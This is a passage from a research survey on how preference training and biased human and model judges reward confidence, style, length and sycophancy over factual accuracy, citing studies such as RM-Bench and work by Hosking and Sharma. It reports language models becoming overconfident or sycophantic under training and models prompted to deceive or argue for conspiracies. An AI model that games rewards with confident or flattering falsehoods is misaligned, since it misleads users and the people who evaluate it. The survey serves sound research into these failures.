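| Confident and wrong | 1.5 | 4.48 | 25% | 40.0% | 14% | 21.4% |
| Hedged and right | 0.3 | 1.35 | 50% | 24.1% | 39% | 17.9% |
| Hedged and wrong | 0 | 1.00 | 10% | 3.6% | 21% | 7.2% |
| Accuracy | | | 65% | 56.5% | 65% | 71.5% |

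In the first case, E[w] is 2.80 and Cov(c, w) is −0.24, so accuracy falls by 8.5 percentage points. Confident errors rise from 25% of all answers to 40%. The average wrong answer has a higher reward than the average right one (1.07 compared with 0.65) because most wrong answers are confident, even though the judges prefer correct answers at each level of confidence.

In the second case, training on the same judges' preferences makes the model more accurate. Confidence is unrelated to error, so rewarding it does not lower accuracy, and the small reward for correctness raises accuracy. A preference for confidence therefore lowers accuracy only if confident answers are wrong more often than hedged ones.

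If judges follow the Bradley-Terry model, the new model beats the old one in about 60% of comparisons in the first case and 61% in the second, so the win rate would not distinguish the two cases. Users get more confident errors in both. In the second case, these errors increase from 14% to 21.4% of answers even though accuracy rises.

Better judging could reverse the first result. Accuracy would hold steady if correctness were worth about 0.66 instead of 0.3. Judges would then pick a right answer over an equally confident wrong one 66% of the time, up from 57%. This improvement is fairly modest, given how strong the preference for confidence is in this example.

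Strengthening the optimization by lowering β can reduce accuracy at first and then raise it. In the first case, lowering β from 1 to 0.5 reduces accuracy slightly further, to 55.6%, but lowering it to 0.1 raises accuracy to 92%. Answers that are both confident and right earn the highest reward, so with strong enough optimization they replace all the others. I would not expect accuracy to recover like this in real models, because that requires a reward that reliably identifies true answers and a model that can distinguish its true answers from its false ones.

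*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that the information needed to separate right answers from wrong ones is often missing even from a model's internal states. Training can easily teach such a model to sound confident, but not to pick true answers it has no way of recognizing. If only the reward for confidence had any effect, accuracy in the first case would fall to 49% at β = 1, and extra pressure would not restore it.

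### How well the condition predicts real behaviour

Shapira and colleagues tested the condition on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward.

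Shapira and colleagues then sampled several answers from a model and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more samples produced more sycophantic answers on the prompts where the average reward favoured agreement, and fewer on the rest, as the covariance condition predicts. The reward favoured the truth on most prompts. However, they calculated the average rewards using answers from a model instructed to agree or to correct, and these may differ from the rewards for answers a model would write without such instructions.

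They also find that whether annotators' bias ends up in the reward depends on the average log-odds of preferring the wrong answer, across pairs that contain one right and one wrong answer. A majority preference for wrong answers is not enough. For example, suppose there are ten equally common correct answers, and a wrong answer wins 60% of its comparisons against nine of them but only 1% against the tenth, which is outstanding. It wins 54% of comparisons overall, yet its reward is below the average reward of the correct answers, because a 1% win rate is so far from even in log-odds that it outweighs the nine 60% win rates. A few very convincing correct answers in the comparison data could therefore do a lot to keep the bias out of the reward, at least when optimization is weak enough for average rewards to decide the outcome.

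An experiment by Lamparth and colleagues suggests that ordinary RLHF does not always have a negative covariance. They trained a small Llama model against a public reward model, and both its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and its expressed confidence stayed at their original levels. When they added a length penalty, the model's answers became shorter, but it also became more confident and less accurate. They argue that removing one route to a high reward pushes training towards another. If so, correcting only for length might worsen overconfidence.

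The dependence on the starting model may also help explain why standard DPO did not increase hallucination in every model in the F-DPO experiments. Hallucination fell in two of the seven models, and those two started with by far the highest rates, above 40%. But seven models are too few to establish a pattern.

### Truthful judges can still distort a model

The problems described so far come from judges who reward something besides truth. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines a case without this problem. The experiment started with a small language model that accurately predicted the probability of each of 12 possible outcomes when a simulated robot pushed a cube. A judge then compared pairs of outcomes and always chose the one closer to what had happened.

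Bradley-Terry training on these comparisons moved 33 to 43 percentage points of the model's probability onto outcomes that never occurred under the conditions in question. An outcome can win comparisons by being close to what happened, even if it never happens itself. More comparisons did not help, because the training objective itself rewarded the distorted probabilities. Training on the same comparisons with an objective that accounted for the judge's rule left at most 1.4 points on such outcomes.

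This was one model on one narrow task, and the judge compared outcomes by their distance from the truth, which people comparing chatbot answers may not do. Something similar could still happen with text. If a biography with a date one year off regularly beats biographies with worse errors, training will raise that biography's probability, even though the date is wrong.

### Longer answers

The covariance identity also applies to quantities other than accuracy, such as the number of errors in an answer. If the share of claims that are correct stays constant, any reward for length increases the number of errors.

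Suppose half of a model's answers contain 10 claims and half contain 20, and 90% of the claims are correct at both lengths. If the longer answers have a reward one point higher and β = 1, training raises their share from 50% to 73%. Precision stays at 90%, but the average number of errors per answer rises from 1.5 to 1.73. The chance of an error-free answer falls. If errors are independent, 35% of the shorter answers have no errors, compared with 12% of the longer ones.

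Judges who dislike errors may still reward extra claims if they miss most of the errors. Suppose a judge values a correct claim as much as they dislike an error they notice, and errors they miss don't affect the reward. If they notice every error, an additional claim raises the expected reward only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. If they notice a quarter of errors, the threshold drops to 20%. In FLAME's biographies, about 30% of the net additional facts after DPO were supported. Under these assumptions, a judge who noticed every error would have preferred the shorter versions, while one who noticed only a quarter would have preferred the longer ones.

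### Guessing instead of abstaining

Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks reward guessing, even without any preference for confidence or length. Suppose a model's best guess has probability p of being right, and a benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an "I don't know". The expected score is p for guessing and zero for abstaining, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. If a wrong answer loses k points, guessing is better only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of one point, 75% for three and 90% for nine.

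"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades answers from 1 to 10. Even under its grading instructions, "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing made-up facts.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* how this can stop developers from adopting a fix. They had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9% of questions, but it also cut correct answers from 71% to 61%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change. But with a one-point penalty for each error, the score rose from 0.43 to 0.52. The other three models showed the same pattern.

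This argument is about which models and methods developers keep. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* extends it to reward models, but assumes that abstentions and wrong answers get the same score. Pairwise judges, however, can prefer an honest "I don't know" to an answer they can see is false.

How strongly preference training favors guessing over abstaining depends on how many errors the judges miss. Assume that judges prefer an abstention to a guess only when they notice that the guess is wrong. If they miss a share u of wrong guesses, a guess that is right with probability p wins with probability p + u(1 − p). A reward model trained on their choices that cannot check facts itself will give guesses the higher reward whenever this is above one half. If judges catch every error, that happens only when p is above 50%, the same threshold as on a benchmark that deducts one point for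 a wrong answer. If they miss 30% of errors, the threshold falls to 29%. If they miss half or more, any guess with some chance of being right is better than abstaining, as on benchmarks that don't penalize wrong answers.

Even with perfect judges, part of the problem would remain, because a comparison records which answer won but not how much better it was. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves this more generally. When something that affects the judgments is hidden from the reward model, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their average chance of winning, which can differ from ranking them by their average value. Here the hidden fact is whether the guess is true. A guess about a drug dose that is right 60% of the time would win 60% of its comparisons with "I don't know", and so get the higher reward, even if a wrong dose did ten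 times as much harm as a right one did good.

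## Experiments with human judges that vary style and correctness separately

Several research groups have deliberately changed the style of answers, or shown people convincing false answers, and recorded how people reacted. They did this because ordinary preference pairs don't show how much judges reward style or how many errors they miss.

### What a factual error costs an answer

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, started with 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models wrote most of these texts, and the rest were reference texts from the source datasets. One group of crowdworkers rated each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A different group marked whether it contained any of ten kinds of error, such as refusing a reasonable request, repeating itself, including irrelevant material,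 making a false statement, or misrepresenting something in the request (which the paper calls inconsistency).

They then fitted a regression that predicts a text's score from its errors. The weight on each kind of error is the expected drop in score when that error is present. Refusals had the largest weight. Factual errors and inconsistency also lowered the score, but by much less. Four of the ten kinds had no weight, but these appeared in less than 1% of texts, so the regression could hardly have detected their effect.

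The low weight on factual errors may be reasonable, since a how-to guide with one wrong detail can still be more useful than a refusal. The regression also probably understates how much people mind factual errors. Crowdworkers agreed less about these than about any other kind of error (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.94 for refusals), and noisy labels pull a regression weight towards zero. If the error-checkers missed many false statements, then many texts in the "no error" group contained errors, which would also make the measured effect of errors too small.

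If judges penalise refusals more than false statements, a reward model trained on their scores will score guessing above abstaining. Hosking and colleagues counted only refusals of reasonable requests, so the large weight they found may not apply to an honest "I don't know" in reply to a question with no good answer.

The experiment also included a check on the crowdworkers' attention. Some pairs contained a text that the same model had written for a different request. Crowdworkers correctly rated the misplaced text lower more than 97% of the time. But they also marked it as factually wrong more often, even though they were told to judge facts regardless of the request. Apparently, people who form a bad impression of an answer assume that its facts are wrong. A good impression could likewise lead them to assume that the facts are right.

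### Assertive answers and missed errors

For their second experiment, Hosking and colleagues generated five sets of new answers, 1,500 in total. For four of the sets, they gave the model an added instruction that the crowdworkers could not see. One told it to sound cautious and uncertain, as if unfamiliar with the topic, and another told it to be authoritative and persuasive. The other two asked for simple or complex language. The three researchers then checked a sample of 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the share of answers that the crowdworkers and the researchers each marked as containing an error, excluding refusals.

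| Hidden instruction | False statements: crowdworkers | False statements: authors | Inconsistency: crowdworkers | Inconsistency: authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

Crowdworkers found the most false statements in the cautious answers and the fewest in the assertive ones, while the authors found the reverse. For every ten answers that the authors marked as false, crowdworkers marked about six when the tone was cautious, two when it was ordinary, and one when it was assertive. Complex language had no comparable effect on judgments of fact.

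This is close to the worst case in the mathematics of preference training, where judges reward confidence and confident answers are wrong more often. However, the higher error rate among assertive answers is the less certain of the two findings, because the reported percentages correspond to 6 of 48 cautious answers and 14 of 57 assertive ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The widening gap between the two groups, from 5 percentage points for cautious answers to 22 for assertive ones, is harder to attribute to chance.

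The instructions also changed more than tone. The cautious instruction raised refusals from 3.5% to 24% of answers, and the remaining cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. When the researchers asked Cohere's Command model how to make sloe gin, the cautious answer explained ordinary gin instead, while the assertive answer gave a recipe that began with boiling the berries. Crowdworkers may have done better on cautious answers partly because there was less to check. Changing only the hedges in a fixed answer would have been a cleaner test.

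The authors are also imperfect experts. They designed the experiment, could presumably recognize an assertive answer, and concede that their labels are not strictly unbiased. Still, only a very large bias could turn 2% into 25%.

The crowdworkers failed even though their instructions told them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. Their pay suggests that many may have worked too quickly to do so. They earned £0.60 per pair of answers, and median earnings were above £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time they had to look for seven kinds of error in both answers and rate the quality of each.

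### From assertive answers to assertive models

A third group of crowdworkers rated how assertive each answer was. These ratings correlated with the quality scores at 0.68, compared with 0.53 for complexity. Answers written under the cautious instruction scored lowest for quality, and those written under the assertive instruction scored slightly higher than ordinary ones.

The correlation does not establish that people reward an assertive tone. Good answers may come across as more assertive because they are good. This is more likely because crowdworkers judged how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was, and a correct, well-argued answer tends to be more persuasive than a poor one. The hidden instructions are better evidence of cause and effect, but they changed the answers' content as well as their tone.

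Hosking and colleagues also found that, at any given level of quality, Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, gave more assertive answers than the other models, and Command 52B gave the least assertive ones. They offer this as preliminary evidence that RLHF raises assertiveness more than quality.

This comparison is very weak evidence because the two models differ in size, developer and training data, and Command had also been trained on preference scores, though in a different way. Blunsom and Bartolo worked at Cohere, which makes Command. In the sloe gin example, Llama 2 warned, without any added instruction, that making it at home might be illegal and that some recipes might be toxic. A judge could reasonably call that answer either assertive or timid. Comparing one base model before and after RLHF would give much stronger evidence, as Hosking and colleagues acknowledge.

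All the models in the study date from 2023 or earlier. Newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, but their remaining errors may be harder to find, so it is unclear whether this helps judges. RLHF can increase how often evaluators approve wrong answers, so the share of errors that people catch may change as training proceeds.

### Convincing falsehoods against corrections

Hosking and colleagues collected a score for each answer. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had people choose between a true answer and a false one. The researchers assembled 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun is yellow when viewed from space. In each test, a user states one misconception and asks for a comment.

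The experiment used three kinds of reply: a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right"; a paragraph explaining why the user was wrong; and a sycophantic reply that argued for the false belief. To get the most convincing sycophantic replies, Sharma and colleagues told a model to deceive subtly, generated 4,096 replies per misconception, and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They describe no such selection for the corrections, so the experiment compared exceptionally polished sycophantic replies with fairly ordinary corrections.

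Sharma and colleagues sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty by how likely Anthropic's model Claude 2 rated each one to be true. The easiest level includes "climate change is a hoax". The hardest includes the claim that every atom has a unique number of protons, neutrons and electrons. A few items are debatable, such as whether a keto diet is safe and effective for weight loss. They concede that some of the statements may be true, in which case the "sycophantic" reply could be the right choice.

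The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply above the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored the explained correction above the sycophantic reply, but at the hardest level the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time. The 95% figure is less worrying given that a bare correction contains almost no information beyond being true, and that the sycophantic replies had already been selected using a similar reward model. Adding an explanation greatly improved the correction's results, which suggests that detail was a large part of what the reward model rewarded. Rewarding detail favours accuracy only if true answers are as detailed as false ones.

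Human judges saw only the explained corrections and the sycophantic replies. Five crowdworkers judged each pair under instructions not to check facts with outside sources, making 1,330 choices in total. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

The crowdworkers chose sycophantic replies more often when the falsehood was more plausible, which suggests that many of them couldn't tell which reply was true. The same process, which selected for persuasiveness, produced the sycophantic replies at every level, so people choosing purely on style should have picked them about equally often at each one. The crowdworkers also hadn't stated the false belief themselves, so they had no reason to feel flattered when a reply agreed with it. Real users who hold the belief might choose the sycophantic reply more often.

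Sharma and colleagues then tested what happens when a reward model selects answers. They again generated 4,096 replies from the model they had told to deceive, and had the Claude 2 reward model pick the best. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen replies were sycophantic. A perfect judge that always picked a truthful reply when one existed would have chosen sycophantic replies about 25% of the time. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the reward model scored a false reply higher than an available truthful one.

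When the researchers began the conversation with a short exchange in which the user asks for factual accuracy and the assistant agrees, the same reward model selected somewhat fewer sycophantic replies. Evidently it could distinguish some true replies from false ones but had been giving truth too little weight. Its selections were still far from those of the perfect judge, and more of the remaining gap may come from failing to recognize the truth.

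Selection by this reward model does not always make answers worse. When Sharma and colleagues used it to choose among 32 answers from a model that had not been instructed to deceive, the chosen answers deferred less to users' mistaken suggestions and less often repeated a user's false claim about who wrote a poem. During reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat such claims and to praise work that users said they liked. The reward model's effect can therefore depend on the optimization method and the answers available to choose from.

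### Fluent, conversational and hesitant chatbots

In related work, communication researchers usually show people a single chatbot and measure how much they trust it. Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* summarizes research in which users rated an eloquent AI system that gave wrong information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers.

A tie between those two systems is what one would expect if eloquence raised ratings about as much as the errors lowered them. If readers had noticed none of the errors and liked eloquence at all, they should have rated the eloquent system higher, so the tie doesn't mean that they ignored accuracy. It is still bad news for a developer who trains on such ratings, because polishing the prose would raise them as much as removing the errors would, and would usually be much easier.

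A conversational manner can have a similar effect. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 people they were testing a new AI health assistant, which then gave each of them false information. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that participants found the information more credible when the chatbot was highly conversational. This held even for blatant falsehoods, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy.

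Every participant in that experiment received false information, so it cannot show whether a conversational style makes people worse at telling truth from falsehood or just more trusting in general. If style raises trust in true and false answers equally, it adds a bonus unrelated to accuracy, and preference training will make a model more conversational but not necessarily less accurate. If it raises trust in false answers more, because it discourages critical thinking, it also shrinks the reward for accuracy. The university's announcement gives no effect sizes.

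Friendliness may matter separately from fluency. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found that a warmer chatbot made people more likely to agree with its incorrect answers. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, report that politeness had the opposite effect when people used a chatbot on a difficult quiz. Politeness and warmth aren't the same thing, and a polite chatbot might, for instance, leave users more room to disagree. These results don't support the broad conclusion that a pleasant style misleads people.

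There is less evidence on expressed uncertainty. *How the chatbot earns your Trust* (Witten, 2025) describes a study in which students at Aalborg University tested the wording of chatbot answers on 24 people. According to the university, participants rated confident answers as more credible and more often chose the confident chatbot as their main source of information. But some distrusted a chatbot that sounded too sure without giving support, and some found "I'm not sure" honest. Because the sample is small, the study is more useful for showing that readers disagree than for estimating the average effect.

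Larger studies also find big differences between readers. Wang (2026), in *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, had American adults use ChatGPT to evaluate claims about climate change. Positive wording and semantically richer answers were associated with higher credibility ratings, but readers' characteristics mattered more, including age, familiarity with ChatGPT and acceptance of the scientific consensus. The study did not assign wording at random, so the link with style is only a correlation. If the link is real, the choice of annotators could affect preference data more than moderate changes in writing style.

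False content can also appeal to people in its own right. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. People whose model argued for the theory rated it as more informative and collaborative than people whose model argued against it, and they reported greater trust in AI afterwards.

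The same models argued both sides, so a general difference in fluency is an unlikely explanation. There may be more to say about a hidden plot than about why there is no good evidence for one. When Costello and colleagues told the model to provide only accurate information, its arguments for conspiracies became much less persuasive, which suggests that invented or misleading details had accounted for much of their persuasiveness. This resembles the reward model's preference for explained replies over bare corrections, and supports the idea that people reward detail whether or not it is true.

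None of these experiments varied lists, headings or other formatting. Researchers have measured how formatting affects people's judgments mainly in studies that also test model judges. The evidence on length is also indirect. Hosking and colleagues found that people gave longer answers higher scores until the answers became repetitive, but they did not assign length at random.

### Do judges prefer style, or miss the errors?

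Suppose a confident wrong answer beats a plain correct one in 42% of comparisons. One possibility is that 40% of judges notice the error and always reject the wrong answer, while the other 60% miss it and choose the confident answer 70% of the time. Another is that every judge notices the error and 42% choose the wrong answer anyway, because they find it more useful or pleasant to read. The preference data look the same in both cases. Showing judges every error would reduce the figure to zero in the first case and leave it at 42% in the second.

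If judges miss errors, developers need better checking, which might mean more time, more expertise or access to sources. If judges notice errors but don't penalize them enough, better checking won't help. Developers then have to change what they ask judges for, for example by collecting separate ratings for accuracy and giving them more weight in training.

A judge who cannot check a claim may also use style as a clue to accuracy, reasonably thinking that a confident writer is more likely to know the answer. This is often a fair assumption with language models, since *Wrong with Confidence* found more errors in hedged answers than in unhedged ones. But style becomes a poor clue when something other than knowledge determines the tone, as it did when Hosking and colleagues told models to sound assertive. Preference training could have the same effect if it rewards a confident tone in all answers.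 Judges who use style as a clue to accuracy want the truth, so better checking should help them too.

Most of the evidence from these experiments suggests that people miss errors. Crowdworkers overlooked nearly all the false statements in assertive answers even when asked to find them. Sharma and colleagues' judges did worse when the falsehoods were more plausible. Costello and colleagues found that correcting people after the conversation reversed the effect of the arguments for conspiracies, which would be unlikely if people had already noticed the falsehoods and didn't care.

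In a study by Hosking and colleagues, the crowdworkers who checked answers for errors also rated overall quality. In almost every error category, these workers' quality scores were more closely related to errors than the scores of people who had not been looking for errors. This fits the idea that people take errors into account once they notice them. The evidence is only suggestive, because the same people supplied both the error labels and the quality scores, and anyone with a low opinion of an answer may have marked it down on both.

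The InstructGPT results are the main evidence on the other side, because OpenAI's contractors preferred the RLHF models even though they marked more invented claims in those models' answers. Such claims are fairly easy to spot when the task supplies a text. Judges may knowingly prefer flawed answers more often when the errors are visible and seem minor, and miss errors more often when checking takes effort, as it mostly does for open-ended factual questions such as requests for biographies.

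Much of this research measures trust in a single chatbot rather than a choice between two answers, and a reader can find a chatbot credible but still prefer a competitor. Side-by-side comparison may also expose errors, because two answers that give different dates cannot both be right. Experiments with one chatbot at a time may therefore overstate how many errors annotators would miss when comparing pairs, at least when the two answers disagree on something specific.

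### Whether checking helps

The Penn State experiment also tested ways to get people to check answers. Some participants saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had an optional button for verifying the answer, or a button they had to click before continuing, and the rest had no warning or button. The icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. When checking was available, nearly half of participants did it.

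People who chose to click may already have been more sceptical, which would exaggerate the benefit of the optional button. The compulsory button avoids this problem, but McVerry doesn't report its effect separately. Yazan and colleagues also found, in a search task with fact-checking tools, that some people always checked the chatbot's answers and others never did. People continued to rely on the chatbot despite the tools. Those who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate, though they may also have been more careful in general.

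Developers have more control over paid annotators than over the public, and can require them to check facts. But letting annotators look things up is not enough. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers had access to Google and found false statements in 4% of ordinary answers, while the researchers themselves found them in 20%. The difference presumably came from time, care and skill. Hosking and colleagues suggest using a selected pool of annotators with training and incentives, or combining several annotators' judgments more carefully.

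How developers combine annotators' judgments affects how many factual errors they catch. Hosking and colleagues used the most common verdict among an answer's annotators, typically four, so an error that only one person noticed didn't count. Suppose each of four annotators independently has a one in four chance of noticing an error. At least three of them will notice it only 5% of the time, but at least one will notice it 68% of the time. Majority voting makes sense for matters of taste, where a lone dissenter may just have unusual preferences, but for factual errors it can overrule the only annotator who looked the claim up. Following up every objection would catch many more errors, though developers would also have to investigate some false alarms.

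## Tests of model judges and reward models

Reward models and model judges, rather than people, make many of the comparisons that developers use to train and rank language models. Experiments on these models can be much better controlled than experiments on people, because a researcher can give a model thousands of pairs of answers that differ in a single feature. Doing this with crowdworkers would be slow and expensive.

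### Changing one feature at a time

The basic method is a counterfactual test, which measures how a judge's score changes when an answer is altered in only one respect. Researchers can change the style while keeping the content fixed, for example by turning a paragraph into a bulleted list, then compare the effect on the score with that of inserting an error without changing the style. If a list raises the score by more than a false date lowers it, a wrong answer with a list can beat a plain correct one, even though the judge penalizes the error.

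The test needs some pairs in which the wrong answer has a stylistic feature, such as a list, and others in which the right answer has it. If only the wrong answers have lists, a judge that always prefers answers without lists will get every pair right without checking any facts. The edits that create these pairs must also change nothing else, which is difficult because a model that shortens an answer may drop some of its content.

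### A subtle error against a richer style

Singhal and colleagues, among others, warned in 2023 that preference optimization could reward style over substance. Partly in response to such warnings, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built *RM-Bench*, a test that varies both style and correctness. For each chat prompt, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer and then a version with factual errors, and human annotators checked both. GPT-4o also put each answer into three styles: a short summary, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown, which adds headings, bold type and lists.

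Pairing each of a prompt's three right answers with each of its three wrong ones gives nine comparisons. Liu and colleagues call a comparison easy if the right answer has the richer style, normal if the styles match, and hard if the wrong answer has the richer style. Other parts of the benchmark cover mathematics, code and safety.

In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a sentence that correctly said the Schrödinger's cat thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the sentence false but lowered the score by only 0.01. Adding a clause about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" to the false sentence then raised its score to 4.66, 0.18 above the true sentence's score.

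Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. The table shows how often four of them scored the right answer higher than the wrong one, averaged over all four subject areas. Guessing would give 50%.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| BTRM (Qwen2 7B) | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% |
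| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

Skywork had the best overall average but scored slightly below chance on hard comparisons. For this model, a richer style roughly offset the advantage of a correct answer. Its score on normal comparisons was also low. If it guessed whenever it couldn't distinguish the answers, it identified the right one without guessing in only about half of those pairs.

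SOLAR did better on hard comparisons than on easy ones, so it must have leaned towards plainer answers. A test with only hard comparisons would have ranked it far above Skywork, even though SOLAR was worse at finding the right answer when styles matched. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) later used a sample of RM-Bench in which every right answer was a short summary and every wrong one had Markdown. They found that the labels were highly predictable from style differences alone.

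Some of the style effect in RM-Bench may reflect a reasonable preference for detail. Skywork's hard accuracy was lowest in mathematics (28.4%) and code (30.7%), where a short summary may leave out working or explanation that a reader wants. In the chat questions, the detailed wrong answers were also about 16% longer than the detailed right ones, so a reward model that scores longer answers higher would slightly favour the wrong answer even in a normal comparison.

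Nemotron scores correctness and verbosity separately, but in mathematics and code its correctness scores for right and wrong answers largely overlapped. Giving correctness more weight can't help much when an error doesn't lower the correctness score.

Liu and colleagues also compared four reward models with the language models trained on them using PPO. The better a reward model did on hard chat comparisons, the less the language model trained on it depended on length and Markdown for its score from a model judge. Four models are too few to establish much, but this is direct evidence that a reward model's stylistic preferences carry over to the language model it trains.

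### One false fact against a change of tone

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) ran the counterfactual test on a model judge, GPT-4o mini. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a 500-prompt benchmark in which the judge compares a model's answers with those of an early GPT-4. They altered every answer from a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B model in one of four ways and measured how far the model's score fell.

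| Change to every answer | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording, with no synonyms or unusual words | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Obnoxious, sarcastic tone | 96% |

These are percentages of the original score. The benchmark's standard judge gave the unaltered model a win rate of 40.8%, which false facts would reduce to about 35% and sarcasm to less than 2%.

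The comparison with sarcasm is a bit unfair, since it sets one false statement against a change to every sentence, and many human readers would also reject an obnoxious answer. Shortening is a more relevant comparison. GPT-4o mini had instructions not to change or remove any factual claims when it compressed the answers, but the compressed versions lost almost five times as much as those with a false fact. GPT-4o mini may have dropped useful explanation, though. Repetitive wording caused only a small loss, so the judge didn't heavily penalize every unattractive change of style.

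Feuer and colleagues also asked four judges for separate verdicts on style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness. Across the tested models, the style verdict correlated with the overall verdict at 0.999, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. A correlation that close to 1 suggests that the judges may have repeated their overall verdict when asked about style, so it doesn't show that style alone decided the overall verdict.

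The paper's training results bear more directly on accuracy. Feuer and colleagues compared three models, each trained with SFT on a different dataset, with versions that were also trained with DPO. In the table, world knowledge is the average accuracy on benchmarks with known answers.

| SFT dataset | Arena-Hard score, before and after DPO | World knowledge, before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 |
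| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 |

The judge preferred all three models after DPO, but their scores on the knowledge benchmarks fell, which a developer looking only at the judge's score would have missed. The losses were small, and unlike FLAME's evaluation, these benchmarks don't count false statements in long answers. The experiment also doesn't show that a bias toward style in the preference pairs caused the losses, because it didn't include DPO on pairs without that bias.

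### Hedged and confident answers

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tested confident wording, which *RM-Bench* and *Style Outweighs Substance* did not, and found that reward models gave higher scores to answers with high stated confidence regardless of their quality. Correcting the rewards for this made the trained language models better calibrated without reducing their accuracy, so preference training does not have to produce this overconfidence.

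The bias persists in newer reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the one that then led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They changed only the opening of an answer, from "The answer is" to "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". This isolates the effect of the wording, which Hosking and colleagues' experiment could not do because their instruction to sound cautious also changed the content.

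All five reward models preferred a direct wrong answer to the same answer with a hedge. Adding the hedge to a correct answer also made them choose it over a wrong one 22.6% less often on average. It's reasonable to prefer a direct correct answer to a hedged correct one. But if hedges also lower the scores of wrong answers, a language model can raise its reward by removing them everywhere. Its errors then become more assertive, and its accuracy may fall if its direct answers are wrong more often than its hedged ones.

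Fein and colleagues removed much of this bias without retraining. They took the average difference between a reward model's internal activations for hedged and direct answers, and subtracted that component before the model computed its score. Each reward model then scored the direct version higher on questions where it ranked the right answer above the wrong one, and the hedged version higher where it ranked the wrong answer above the right one. So the reward models had some information about when they were likely to be wrong, but a general penalty for hedging had masked it in their scores.

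The same method was much less effective against sycophancy and against preferences for particular language models' writing styles. Fein and colleagues think several entangled features produce these biases, so removing one direction in the activations isn't enough.

### Length, and what length control leaves uncorrected

Newer reward models have changed more in how they treat length. Fein and colleagues paired wrong solutions to school mathematics problems, each about 184 words long, with correct solutions of about 171 words, and then with padded correct solutions of about 477 words. A reward model with no length bias should choose the correct solution equally often in both cases.

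A reward model from 2023 did no better than chance at ordinary lengths but usually chose the correct solution when it was padded, evidently because it rewarded length. Several newer models chose the correct solution less often when it was padded. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

Benchmarks can correct for length after the judging. Length-controlled AlpacaEval (Dubois et al., 2024) fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, with separate terms for the tested model, the difference in length between the two answers, and the prompt. It then estimates the win rate with the length term set to zero. In a simplified example with one prompt, the model term is 0.2 and the length term is 0.8. If σ is the logistic function, the model's chance of winning is σ(1.0), or 73%, before the correction and σ(0.2),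 or 55%, after it.

The correction removes only the effect of length. If a model wins because its answers have headings or sound certain, or because the judge missed its errors, it keeps that advantage.

The regression also can't easily tell padding from useful content. *Judging the Judges* includes 25 pairs in which the longer answer was complete and the shorter one was the same text cut to about 40% of its length. All five judges correctly preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time. If a model's answers are longer because they are more complete, length control may take away some of the credit the model deserves.

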